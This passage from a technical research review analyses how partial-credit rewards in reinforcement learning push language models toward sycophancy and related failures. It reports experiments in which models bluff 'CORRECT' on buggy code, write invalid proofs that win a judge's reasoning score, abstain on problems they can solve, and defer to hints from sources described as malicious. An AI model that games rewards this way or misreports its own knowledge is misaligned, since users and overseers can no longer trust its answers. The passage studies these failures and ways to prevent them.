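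When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, the partial reward could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the model initially followed the two instructions about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. Llama-3.2-3B and OLMo-2-1B showed the same patterns.

In the uneven case, however, the all-or-nothing reward taught both instructions in only about half of the runs, and in the rest the model learned neither. Few responses followed both instructions at the start, so the model learned both only if training sampled enough of them. A developer might therefore have to choose between a model that reliably follows one instruction and an even chance of one that follows both.

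With some other pairs of instructions, the model quickly learned to follow both under the partial reward, even though it initially followed one far more often than the other. The all-or-nothing reward sometimes failed on these pairs, especially when the model almost never followed both instructions at the start. Starting probabilities are therefore a useful warning sign, but they don't determine the result.

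Partial credit probably does its harm before the model has mastered the easy instruction. Once every sampled response follows that instruction, the partial reward is 0.5 or 1 and the all-or-nothing reward is 0 or 1. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, so both rewards produce the same advantages. The partial reward can do lasting damage only if responses that follow just the easy instruction have by then displaced those that follow both.

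### Limiting when the credit applies

One way to limit this damage is to give partial credit only while a question is too hard for the model. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) breaks such questions into sub-questions and gives credit for a correct sub-answer only if all the earlier ones are also correct, so the model can't earn credit by guessing a later step. Once the average reward on a question reaches a set threshold, only the final answer counts. Shang and colleagues cite work in which a similar switch gave better results than using a binary reward from the start, on tasks where the model almost never succeeded at first.

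The switch from partial credit to a binary reward has to come before the model settles on partly correct answers. If the model almost never samples a correct answer, the binary reward gives it no more signal than it would have at the start of training.

Another approach is to keep partial credit from making an unfinished solution score higher than a finished one. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) rewards a model for reaching intermediate points in a reference solution. If the model earned credit only for the points it reached, a failed attempt that reached many of them could score higher than a successful one that took a different route. When the model reaches a later point, the method therefore gives full credit for any earlier points that are no longer needed. The paper proves that this reward has the same best policies as a reward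 for the final answer alone, assuming that some policy reaches the goal almost surely. That assumption excludes questions on which even the model's best attempt may fail, which are the ones where the pull toward deference is strongest.

### How a KL penalty softens the threshold

A KL penalty changes the optimal policy. Training now maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which is the sum over all answers of π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)). Here π₀(a) is the starting model's probability of giving answer a to the same prompt, including the cue.

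To find the best policy, take the derivative of this objective with respect to each π(a), while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1. The result is that π(a) is proportional to

π₀(a) × exp(R(a)/β),

where R(a) is the expected reward of answer a. Guo and colleagues use this formula for a reward R that a model earns only by choosing the hinted answer, and in that case training adds R/β to the answer's log-odds.

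With partial credit, the suggested answer has an expected reward of α + (1 − α)q and the model's own answer has p. Dividing the formula for one by the formula for the other shows that training shifts the log-odds of the suggested answer against the own answer by

(α + (1 − α)q − p)/β.

The shift is positive under the same condition that makes deference the best-paid choice without a penalty. With β at 0.1, α at 0.5, q at 0 and p at 0.4, it is (0.5 − 0.4)/0.1 = 1, so the odds rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The table gives the factor for other values, again with α at 0.5 and q at 0:

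| p | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 22,000 |
| 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.00005 |

A small β produces something close to the sharp threshold rule, while a larger β makes the change gradual, so the model defers somewhat more often below the cutoff and somewhat less often above it.

The credit's effect is larger than a factor of 2.7, because a binary reward would have made C much rarer. Suppose the starting model answers A 60% of the time, C 10%, and B and D 15% each. The chances of being right are 0.4 for A, 0 for C, and 0.3 each for B and D. With β at 0.1, a binary reward would train the model to answer A 84% of the time and C 0.3%. With α at 0.5, the model would instead answer A 61% of the time and C 28%. Compared with the binary reward, the credit multiplies the odds of C against A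 by e⁵, or about 150.

The starting probabilities also move the point at which C becomes more common than A. This happens when p is below

α + (1 − α)q + β log(π₀(C)/π₀(A)).

In the example, C starts out one-sixth as likely as A, so the cutoff falls from 0.50 to 0.32. If a stronger cue made A and C equally likely at the start, the cutoff would return to 0.50. A KL penalty therefore gives more protection to a model that rarely follows suggestions at the start of training than to one that already tends to follow them.

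The formula assumes that the policy can set any probabilities and that training reaches the optimum. In practice, a penalty may leave training less time to reach it, or the model may generalize from other questions in ways the formula doesn't account for.

### Credit for good-looking reasoning

Developers sometimes reward the quality of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. In *H2R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) tested what happens when wrong answers can also earn the reward for reasoning. They used mathematics problems with three linked sub-questions, the last usually asking for a proof. A second language model judged whether each response was correct and scored its reasoning from 1 to 5.

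In their main design, which they call a hard gate, a correct response earned 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for its reasoning score, and a wrong one earned 0. A soft gate gave wrong responses some credit for reasoning, and a version without a gate added the rewards for correctness and reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each reward, providing expert solutions to the first two sub-questions during training but not during testing.

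| Reward | Accuracy | Wrong responses with a reasoning score of 3 or more | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 45.65% | 0.0% | 3.89 |
| Soft gate | 41.30% | 18.7% | 3.45 |
| No gate | 39.13% | 34.2% | 3.21 |

Tu and colleagues attribute the result to the form of the questions. The last sub-question often states the conclusion to be proved, so a model can copy that conclusion and put invalid steps before it that look like a proof. Rewarding good-looking reasoning in wrong answers didn't even improve the reasoning scores, which were highest when only correct answers could receive credit for reasoning.

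The credit can have this effect even if a correct proof would get a higher reward than a wrong one. If the version without a gate used the same weights as the main design, a wrong proof with a reasoning score of 3 would get 0.3 and a correct one with the same score would get 0.9. But when all the sampled proofs are wrong, the most convincing one gets the highest reward, just as C does in a group with no correct answer. This could happen often, because Tu and colleagues sampled only two responses per prompt. If the attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 40% of the time would fail on both samples in 36% of groups.

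The accuracy differences are suggestive, but the test set had only 46 problems, and the three accuracies correspond to averages of 21, 19 and 18 correct answers. The three hard-gate runs ranged from 20 to 22 correct, so the soft gate's average was only one problem below the lowest of them. The 0.0% also needs careful interpretation, because a hard gate guarantees that wrong responses earn nothing but doesn't by itself stop a model from writing convincing wrong proofs.

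## Experiments that pay for an answer no checker can confirm

The closest experimental test of the threshold uses tasks in which one verdict, such as "this program is correct", always earns a reward because nothing can check it. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models on such tasks to find out when the models would stop looking for bugs and call every program correct.

### Three tasks with a sure reward

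In the code task, the model gets a short Python function and a description of what it should do. Half of the functions are correct, and the other half contain one small change that causes a bug. The model can answer CORRECT, which always earns b, or it can answer BUGGY and give an input on which the function fails. A checker runs that input through the function and a correct version. The answer earns r if the results differ and 0 if they don't. In one example, a function for the nth term of an arithmetic progression multiplies the step by n − 2 instead of n − 1. For the fifth term of a progression that starts at 1 and rises by 2, the correct version returns 9 and the faulty one returns 7, so this input earns r.

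Most runs used logic problems. The model gets some facts, some rules such as "p3 follows from p1 and p2", and a goal. It can answer DERIVABLE with a proof, or UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that does follow from the facts and rules. A valid proof earns 1, a valid list earns r and an invalid list earns 0. DERIVABLE without a valid proof still earns b. The experimenters chose to reward this answer so that DERIVABLE would play the same part as CORRECT in the code task.

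The third task was school mathematics with the option of saying "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ. Adding λ to all three rewards gives b = λ and r = 1 + λ. Here the sure option is saying "I don't know", and the risk is that the model says it about problems it can solve.

Bottman and Oblomkov call a confident but wrong verdict a "bluff" and an honest verdict given with its evidence an "attempt." They define p as the share of the starting model's attempts that the checker accepts.

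### Where honesty should break down

On a buggy program, a bluff earns b for certain and an attempt earns pr on average. If a GRPO group of n answers contains k bluffs and n − k attempts, the expected advantages are

- (n − k)(b − pr)/n for a bluff, and
- k(pr − b)/n for an attempt.

Every mixed group therefore favors attempts when pr is above b and bluffs when pr is below b. Honesty should survive if pr/b is greater than 1.

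Dividing all the rewards by r turns this into partial credit. A valid attempt earns 1, a failed one earns 0 and a bluff earns b/r, so α = b/r and the model should stay honest if p is above α. This is the cutoff for a suggested answer that the model knows is wrong. Bottman and Oblomkov measured p before training, so they had no constant to adjust.

They tested the prediction in seven conditions, using models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Two of the conditions started from logic models that had extra training with b = 0, which raised p. Honesty is the share of buggy programs or underivable goals on which the model gives the honest verdict or, in mathematics, the share of problems it answers. A run survived if honesty ended at 60% or more and collapsed if it ended at 20% or less. The table gives the nearest values of α on either side of the change between survival and collapse.

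| Task and starting model | p | All runs survived at α | All runs collapsed at α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.78 | 1.43 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.77 | 0.72 | No collapse seen |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
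| School mathematics | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

An α above 1 means a bluff earned more than a verified verdict. No run with α below p ended in collapse, and in two conditions models survived with α slightly above p. The code models provide only a weak test, because any threshold between about 0.4 and 0.7 would fit their results, and most entries rest on one or two runs. At α = 0.72, the three-level logic model survived in none of three runs when it started with p = 0.66, and in all three when extra training had raised p to 0.77, which is stronger evidence because α was the same in both cases.

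### Why improvement can rescue a run

The runs that survived with α above p did so because the models got better at the task. To show this, Bottman and Oblomkov used a control they call a lottery. It gives an attempt a reward of r at random, with probability equal to the starting model's p, whether or not the attempt is valid. The average reward is the same at the start, but a model can't raise it by improving.

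Nine matched pairs of runs had α above p. Of the nine runs with the checker, five survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. All nine runs with the lottery collapsed.

In the four checked runs at α = 0.81, the two-level logic model's honesty fell from 99% to between 6% and 48% because bluffs earned more reward than attempts. Meanwhile, the valid share of its attempts rose from 0.77 to at least 0.86. Once that share passed 0.81, attempts earned more reward than bluffs, and honesty climbed back to between 68% and 85%. The recovery has to begin before attempts become too rare for training to reinforce, which is the race in the paper's title.

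A model could also raise its success rate by attempting only easy problems. To check for this, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the trained model's success rate on the problems it attempted with the starting model's success rate on the same problems. Improvement accounted for about 11 points of the 12-point rise in validity, and the choice of easier problems for about one.

Close to the threshold, whether a run survives depends on chance. At α = 0.83, one of two runs with the two-level model survived. For the three-level model at α = 0.72, the experimenters recorded a forecast before the runs finished, giving each checked run a 4% to 13% chance of surviving. None of the three survived, but they ended between 20% and 47% honest, compared with almost zero under the lottery. Their honesty had first fallen further than the forecast mostly allowed for.

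### The pull from correct programs

In some runs, the models initially lost their honesty even though α was well below p. At α = 0.59, the share of buggy programs that the Qwen coder identified fell from 66% to zero by step 30 and recovered only to 39% by step 100.

The cause was the correct programs in the training data. CORRECT is the right verdict on them, so training makes it more likely there, and each update also moves the verdict on other programs. Let h be the probability that the model answers BUGGY on a given program. The program's group pushes the log-odds of BUGGY by an amount proportional to

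h(1 − h) × (expected reward of BUGGY − expected reward of CORRECT).

The factor h(1 − h) is zero if the model always gives the same verdict, because there are then no differing verdicts in the group to compare. The difference in rewards is pr − b on a buggy program and −c on a correct one, where CORRECT earns c more.

Let W_t be the total of h(1 − h) over the buggy programs and W_o the total over the correct ones, and let p̃ be the success rate averaged with the same weights. Let s be the effect that an update on a correct program has on a buggy one, relative to the effect of an update on another buggy program. Honesty then rises if

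W_t(p̃r − b) − sW_o·c > 0.

Dividing by W_t·b gives the corrected condition, p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = sW_o·c/(W_t·b).

Bottman and Oblomkov measured s from the models' gradients and found values between 0.89 and 1.03. At the start of training, an update therefore moved the verdict on both kinds of program almost equally, as if the model had a single general tendency to say CORRECT. For the Qwen coder, κ was 0.92 and p̃ was 0.67, so honesty could rise from the first step only if α was below about 0.35, which is less than half the limit of 0.74 from the simple comparison.

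The pull fades as training goes on. Once the model gives the same verdict on nearly every correct program, W_o is close to zero, κ disappears and the simple comparison determines the run's final result. This explains why honesty first dips and then recovers when α is only moderately below p. In the two-level logic task, honesty fell only from 99% to between 84% and 94% at α = 0.72 and α = 0.62.

Removing the correct programs from the training data should remove the dip, and it did in the one run that tested this. At α = 0.59, the coder identified 92% of buggy programs after ten steps, compared with 26% when the data included correct programs. But the training no longer taught it to recognize correct programs, and by step 30 it called all of them buggy.

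In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found a similar interaction between easy and hard questions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of both, penalizing wrong answers and allowing it to refuse. Within ten steps, the median probability that it would answer an easy question fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, even though it was still right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, the median stayed at 1.000. The KL penalty, which pulls the model toward its starting point, did not prevent the collapse because its effect shrinks along with the reward signal as refusal becomes nearly certain. In a single run, a larger model also collapsed but began answering again after more than 6,000 steps.

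### Honesty rose and fell across whole tasks

A model that maximized its expected reward would decide question by question, bluffing only where its own chance of success was below α, but the trained models mostly did not do this. In the mathematics task at α = 0.90, they said "I don't know" to at least 99% of problems, including every problem that the starting model had solved in all eight of its samples. At α = 0.37, they answered nearly everything, including most of the problems they were likely to get wrong. In the logic task, the models lost and regained honesty at the same time on problems with success rates above α and on those with rates below it.

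The model trained on mathematics at α = 0.75 did abstain somewhat selectively. It abstained on 11% of the problems that the starting model had solved at most five times out of eight, and on 1% of the others. These runs lasted only 100 steps, and longer training might have sharpened the difference.

If credit for suggested answers works the same way, a model could start deferring on easy questions because of what it learned on hard ones. That would be worse for users than the threshold rule but easier to detect, since even a test of only easy questions would reveal it.

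### Overpaying the honest verdict

If a verified bug earns much more than CORRECT, the push toward BUGGY can also spread from buggy programs to correct ones. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated from the measured gradients that this effect would dominate once pr/b passed about 2.2, or α fell below about 0.33. They trained each code model once on each side of that threshold.

| Model | α | Buggy programs identified | Correct programs recognized |
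|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen coder | Before training | 66% | 80% |
| Qwen coder | 0.37 (pr/b = 2) | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen coder | 0.24 (pr/b = 3) | 93% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Before training | 65% | 74% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.35 (pr/b = 2) | 66% | 78% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.24 (pr/b = 3) | 87% | 52% |

At pr/b = 3, both models flagged about half of the correct programs as buggy. A developer who counted only the bugs found would have chosen this reward as the best.

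The problem arises because CORRECT earns only b even when it is right, so making b smaller relative to r also weakens the reward for recognizing a correct program. There is less reason to expect this harm from lowering the credit for suggested mistakes, because a right answer that a user suggested would still earn 1 however small α was. The logic task is closer to that case because a valid proof earns 1. In that task, every model trained with b above zero still recognized at least 97.5% of derivable goals at the end.

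### Paying generously first

If a model's success rate rises during training, it may later stay honest under a reward that would have made it bluff at the start. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest training at a low α first, and raising α to the intended value only once the model's success rate exceeds that value. They describe this as rewarding honest verdicts generously at first and then reducing the reward.

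The two-level logic model, trained at α = 0.26 for 100 steps and then at α = 0.81 for another 100, stayed between 89% and 99% honest after the change. Honesty fell sharply in models trained at 0.81 from the start. The three-level model's generous phase was the extra training with b = 0. It then stayed at least 67% honest for 160 steps at α = 0.72 in three runs, whereas the model trained at that value from the start fell to between 4% and 15%.

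The comparison somewhat favors the schedule, because the models with a generous phase also trained longer in total. The three later runs all started from the same improved model, and the two-level result comes from a single run. When that generous phase used the lottery, the success rate did not rise, and honesty fell to 29% after the change, then recovered to 83%. The check during the generous phase thus prevented the fall, but the model could recover without it.

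### Dividing rewards by the group's spread

All of these runs subtracted the group's average reward but did not divide by its standard deviation, as standard GRPO does. The division can move the threshold. Suppose a group of n answers contains one attempt and n − 1 bluffs, with α between 0 and 1. After the division, the attempt has an advantage of √(n − 1) if it is valid and −√(n − 1) if it isn't. On average this is

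(2p − 1)√(n − 1),

which does not contain α. When attempts are rare, training therefore favors them if p is above 0.5 and bluffs if p is below 0.5, whatever the size of the credit. With p = 0.4 and α = 0.1, an attempt earns four times as much as a bluff on average, but the update still makes the bluff more likely.

Che and colleagues derived this result for rewards that penalize wrong answers, where it means that every penalty acts like a penalty of 1. They checked it by attaching a four-parameter switch to a frozen language model and training the switch to choose between answering and refusing. When few samples contained an answer, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 all had the same effect. In the experiments described earlier, the same loss of information stopped models from following the confidence targets in their prompts.

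When the success rate is high, the division can protect honesty instead. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated its effect on the two-level logic model, using groups of eight and the model's measured success on each problem. The division moved the threshold from about α = 0.77 to α = 1, so any credit smaller than the full reward would favor attempts. This is because a group whose attempts are all valid has very little spread when α is close to 1, and dividing by a small number gives those attempts a large advantage. Bottman and Oblomkov did not train a model this way, so the prediction is untested. The threshold also depends on the group size and on how much success rates vary between problems, so two datasets with the same p can have different thresholds.

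### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that calls every goal derivable might no longer be able to tell which goals are derivable. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. They trained the probe on the two-level logic model before reinforcement learning, reaching 99% accuracy, and then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models.

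The probe still usually scored derivable goals above underivable ones, with an AUROC (the chance that a random derivable goal scores above a random underivable one) between 0.92 and 0.99. However, the underivable goals' scores had risen so far that the original cutoff now classified 55% to 98% of them as derivable, in line with the models' answers. In the models that ended up honest, the same cutoff was still right at least 91% of the time.

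Collapse therefore changed the models' verdicts but left the underlying information in place, which supports calling the behavior "bluffing". A probe can show that a model contains information but not how the model uses it, so this result doesn't establish that a collapsed model represents its own answer as false. Bottman and Oblomkov ran the probe only on the logic tasks, and its separation was somewhat weaker for the three-level model.

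### Credit for rejected counterexamples

Partial credit can also change how a model behaves on questions that were not in its training. Zouak and colleagues built 4,707 false statements, each by removing one condition from a real theorem, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find counterexamples to them. After imitation training, they trained it further with GRPO, using either the graded reward described earlier or a simpler one. The simpler reward gave 1 to any proposal for which the statement's conclusion failed, −1 to unreadable output, and 0 to all other proposals and to NONE, the answer for giving up.

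Over four runs, models trained with the two rewards found counterexamples at almost the same rate, 49% with the graded reward and 46% with the simpler one. The models were then tested in the same prompt format on 347 true theorems, which have no counterexamples. Those trained with the graded reward recognized 33% of the theorems as true, and those trained with the simpler one recognized 66%. The original model recognized 27%, and the model trained only by imitation recognized none.

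The difference in rewards may explain this. Under the graded reward, a readable proposal earned more than giving up even if it failed, so a model always did better by proposing something. Under the simpler reward, a failed proposal and giving up both earned 0. In the one pair of runs for which Zouak and colleagues broke down the outcomes, the model trained with the graded reward gave up on false statements 2% of the time, compared with 10% for the model trained with the simpler reward.

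They attribute the difference to the credit for meeting some of a statement's conditions. But the graded reward also penalized giving up, and without the credit for conditions a failed proposal would still have earned 0.30 more than NONE, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. The difference also depended on the prompt. When asked directly whether each theorem was true or false, the models scored 71% and 75%, and in one of the four runs the graded reward did better. Much of the damage was therefore a habit of producing counterexamples when the prompt looked like the training prompts.

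### Varying the credit directly

No published experiment appears to have varied the credit for a wrong answer suggested by a user. Bottman and Oblomkov came closest, but they guaranteed a reward for a fixed verdict that was available in every prompt, and there was no user to agree with. A model may start with a stronger tendency to repeat a user's answer than to say CORRECT, and how often it gives an answer at the start affects how training changes that frequency. Bottman and Oblomkov also fine-tuned the logic and code models beforehand to answer in the required form, and each run lasted at most 200 steps.

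Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, varied the credit for a different sure option. They trained a small neural network to solve mazes. Reaching the goal earned 1, hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0, and walking to an easily reached safe square earned α. At α = 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square. At 0.2, it still reached the goal some of the time but soon stopped improving. At all tested values from 0.3 up, it learned to walk to the safe square every time.

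Every maze had a solution, so a skilled network would have received more reward by going for the goal. The network collapsed because the safe square gave more reward than its attempts did early in training, and it then made too few attempts to improve. Shang and colleagues analysed this kind of stalling near half-rewarded answers, which fits the account of bluffs competing with attempts. Arora and colleagues likewise observed that training worked when α was below the network's current success rate.

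Their remedy changes what training maximizes. Instead of the average reward, it maximizes

(1 − α) × log(probability of success) + α × log(1 − probability of error).

The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, so training keeps pushing the model to attempt the task even after it has begun to favor the safe option. In the mazes, this method gave more successes and fewer errors than adjusting the reward during training. For language models on competition mathematics, with "I don't know" as the safe option and α = 0.8, the method cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by 3.1 percentage points.

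If an attempt succeeds with a fixed probability p, the best policy under the new objective is still to attempt every time when p is at least α. Below that cutoff, the best policy is to attempt a fraction (1 − α)/(1 − p) of the time. At α = 0.5 and p = 0.3, the model would attempt 71% of the time, whereas a model that maximized average reward would never attempt. If the sure option were to repeat a user's wrong answer, the model would still do so the other 29% of the time.

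## How current models respond to suggested answers

Researchers can also test the threshold rule on existing models. If training had taught a model to earn credit by repeating users' mistakes, the model should keep its own answer when its confidence is above a cutoff and repeat the user's answer when its confidence is below it. Guo and colleagues, whose small transformer learned to follow an uninformative source, also measured how three small reasoning models respond to hints. They found a smoother pattern, in which a hint adds roughly the same amount to the suggested answer's log-odds across a wide range of starting probabilities.

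### How much a hint adds

The researchers tested Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4-E2B and SmolLM3-3B. For each model, they chose 800 questions from MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, and picked one option per question regardless of whether it was right. They balanced the choices so that the model's chance of giving the option without a hint ranged from about 0 to 1. They added "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?" or the same hint from "my friend" or "my dog". They sampled each prompt 500 times with Qwen and Gemma and 200 times with SmolLM3.

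A hint from a dog added an average of 2.40 to the suggested answer's log-odds in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma, which multiplies the odds by about 11 and 8. A friend's hint had nearly the same effect. A professor's hint added 3.86 and 3.42, which multiplies the odds by about 47 and 31.

When the suggested answer's probability without a hint was between 0.1 and 0.9, the average shift in its log-odds barely depended on that probability. Guo and colleagues fitted lines relating the log-odds with a hint to the log-odds without one. The slopes for the three models and three sources were between 0.92 and 1.09, where a slope of 1 would mean a constant shift. The probabilities of the options that the hint did not mention also stayed roughly the same relative to one another.

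The size of the shift varied widely between questions, but much of this variation was the same for every source. If a dog's hint moved Qwen unusually far on a question, a friend's hint usually did too (correlation 0.86). Guo and colleagues therefore described each shift as the sum of two numbers, one for the strength of the source and one for how susceptible the model was to the suggested option on that question. This sum accounted for 93% to 98% of the KL divergence between the answer distributions with and without a hint. Fitting a separate shift for every combination of question and source improved this by at most 2.3 percentage points.

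The shared susceptibility also helped predict responses to a source that the researchers had left out for a given question. Predictions that used it had between a quarter and about a third of the error of predictions based only on the source's average strength.

### Why a constant shift can look like a cutoff

A model following the threshold rule would give the suggested answer either always or never. A constant shift changes its probability gradually:

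| Chance of the suggested answer without a hint | After a shift of 1.5 | After a shift of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 37% |
| 10% | 33% | 55% |
| 20% | 53% | 73% |
| 50% | 82% | 92% |
| 80% | 95% | 98% |

A tester who records only the model's most common answer can easily miss the difference. Suppose a model answers A most often on a four-option question and divides its other answers equally among B, C and D. A hint for C with a shift of 1.5 multiplies the odds of C against A by about 4.5, so C becomes the most common answer whenever A started below 60%. The tester would see the model keep its answer when A started above 60% and defer to the hint when A started below 60%, as it would under the threshold rule with α at about 0.54.

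The two patterns can be separated with questions where the model is unsure of the answer but confident that the suggestion is wrong. Suppose a model gives A, B and D a probability of about a third each and C, the suggested answer, only 1%, and the hint comes from a source with no useful information. With α at 0.54, a model following the threshold rule would answer C every time, because nearly certain credit of 0.54 is better than a one-in-three chance of 1. A shift of 1.5 would raise the probability of C only to about 4%.

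The constant shift also fits a bonus for agreeing with the user better than it fits credit given only for wrong suggestions. By the KL formula given earlier, if the hint carried no information, such credit would add α(1 − q)/β to the suggested answer's log-odds, an amount that shrinks to a ninth as q rises from 0.1 to 0.9. A bonus for agreeing with the user, whether or not the user is right, would add the same amount at every q, which is closer to what the three models did. This comparison assumes that the models give each answer about as often as the probability they assign to its being correct, and that training reached its optimum. Neither assumption is known to be true.

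### What rewarding hints did to a small transformer

The synthetic experiment tests whether rewarding a model for following hints can produce this pattern. With a reward of 1 and β at 0.6, the KL formula predicts that training would raise the hinted answer's log-odds by about 1.67 relative to the starting model on the same prompt.

The researchers measured the hint's effect on the trained model by comparing its answers with and without the hint. This effect equals the starting model's response to the hint, plus the change that training made on the hinted prompt, minus the change it made on the same question without the hint. Training substantially changed answers to questions without hints, even though this stage included no such prompts, because both kinds of prompt use the same weights.

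This spillover also made the two sources look more alike. When the starting model responded to each source by a fixed amount, the trained model's responses to the informative and uninformative sources had a correlation of 0.80 across questions. After the researchers removed the effect of the change on unhinted prompts, the correlation was 0.32. So the model can appear susceptible to every source on a question partly because training changed how it answers that question without a hint.

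Like the language models, the trained transformer showed a roughly constant shift over the middle range of probabilities. However, Guo and colleagues chose to analyse it after 5,000 updates because its curves at that point resembled those of the language models. The experiment shows that rewarding hint-following can produce the pattern, but not that the three language models learned it this way, since the researchers didn't have those models' training details or intermediate versions.

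### Following sources that are no better than chance

A constant shift could be a reasonable response to a source that is often right. To test this, Guo and colleagues told Qwen and Gemma how accurate a source was and compared the resulting shift with the one Bayes' rule requires. They used 200 questions for each model.

| Stated accuracy of the source | Shift by Bayes' rule | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
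| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |

When the source of a suggestion was described as 25% accurate, which is no better than chance, the share of Qwen's answers that matched the suggestion still rose from 49% to 85%. Even a stated accuracy of 0%, which rules the suggestion out, produced shifts toward it of 2.00 in Qwen and 1.72 in Gemma. At 95%, Qwen's shift was about right, but Gemma's was less than half of what it should have been. Gemma therefore shifted too much toward suggestions from inaccurate sources and too little toward those from accurate ones.

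The models could move away from an option when told directly that it was wrong. When the hint was that a professor thought the answer was *not* X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But when the hint suggesting X came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the log-odds of X still rose by an average of 0.44 in both. In some of the written reasoning, the models treated the malicious suggestion as an instruction to follow.

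The researchers put the professor's and dog's hints in what looked like a website excerpt, then told the models that the excerpt was untrusted and not to rely on its answer. The warning reduced the shifts by 1.0 to 2.0, but shifts of about 1.0 to 2.1 remained.

These shifts exceed what the evidence supports, but they don't prove that the models gave answers they estimated to be less likely. In one case Qwen wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition", which could reflect a mistaken estimate of q. Either a reward for agreement or a poor understanding of sources could produce the same answer.

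### Larger models

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that larger commercial models were more sensitive to the source of a suggestion. The study tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on questions they answered correctly without a suggestion. Each suggestion endorsed the wrong option that another model found most plausible, which made it more tempting than a random wrong answer.

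The models followed the wrong suggestion more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. They also followed apparently credible sources, such as experts and reference works, far more often than the user. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually switched to the source's. The user still had somewhat more influence than a neutral third party who made the same unsupported claim.

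To test whether the models agreed in order to please the user, the researchers told them either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. In both cases, they also told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's wrong belief had about the same effect in both conditions. This is evidence against the idea that the models agreed to please whoever was reading, but a habit learned from rewards for agreement could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

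A wrong suggestion also has more influence when it comes with an argument. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared three ways of presenting a wrong suggestion. Relative to its level without suggestions, accuracy fell by 34% when the suggestion included a wrong solution that a model had written earlier, and by 11% and 7% in the other two conditions. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the most accurate models without suggestions but were highly vulnerable to these solutions. Some of this deference may have been honest, since a plausible argument is a better reason to change an answer than a bare opinion.

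### Preference training as unplanned credit

The rewards used to train these commercial models are not public, but training on human preferences could plausibly give credit for agreement without any developer choosing a value of α.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* works out when optimizing a reward learned from such preferences makes a model agree more. It assumes that training reaches the optimum given by the KL formula, in which each response has a weight of exp(r/β), where r is its reward. Agreement with a false belief then rises exactly when, among the starting model's responses, those that agree have a higher average weight than those that don't.

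If s is the starting share of responses that agree, the change in that share is

s(1 − s)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where m₁ is the average weight of the agreeing responses, m₀ is the average weight of the rest and Z is the average weight of all responses. The factor s(1 − s) is close to zero when the starting model almost always agrees or almost never does. Preference training therefore has the most room to increase agreement on questions where the starting model wavers.

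When β is large and training changes the model only slightly, whether agreement increases depends on the average rewards for agreeing and correcting. With a smaller β, rare responses with very high rewards can determine the result. Suppose agreeing responses always receive a reward of 1, while corrections receive 3 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Agreeing has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.3, and training with β = 2 increases agreement. But with β = 1, the few corrections that receive 3 have enough weight that training reduces agreement.

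The same is true of the human comparisons behind the reward. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards. Whether agreement earns more reward on average therefore depends on the average log-odds that an agreeing response wins, not on how often it wins. If nine in ten agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time and the tenth wins 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But its average reward is slightly lower than that of corrections, because the reward model has to give the tenth response a very low score to fit its losses.

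To measure how often reward models favor agreement, the researchers used factual questions to which users had added a belief or a challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 correcting ones and scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. If the average correction counts as 1 and an ordinary mistake as 0, then α, the average score for agreeing, is above 1 on these prompts. A model could therefore get a higher reward by agreeing even if it assigned zero probability to the user being right.

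The scores also predicted how selection would change a model's behavior. The researchers sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, the selected responses agreed more often on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less often where it favored correction. Part of the measured preference may be for an encouraging tone rather than for agreement, because the agreeing responses were generated with instructions to be supportive as well.

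### The smallest penalty that stops the rise

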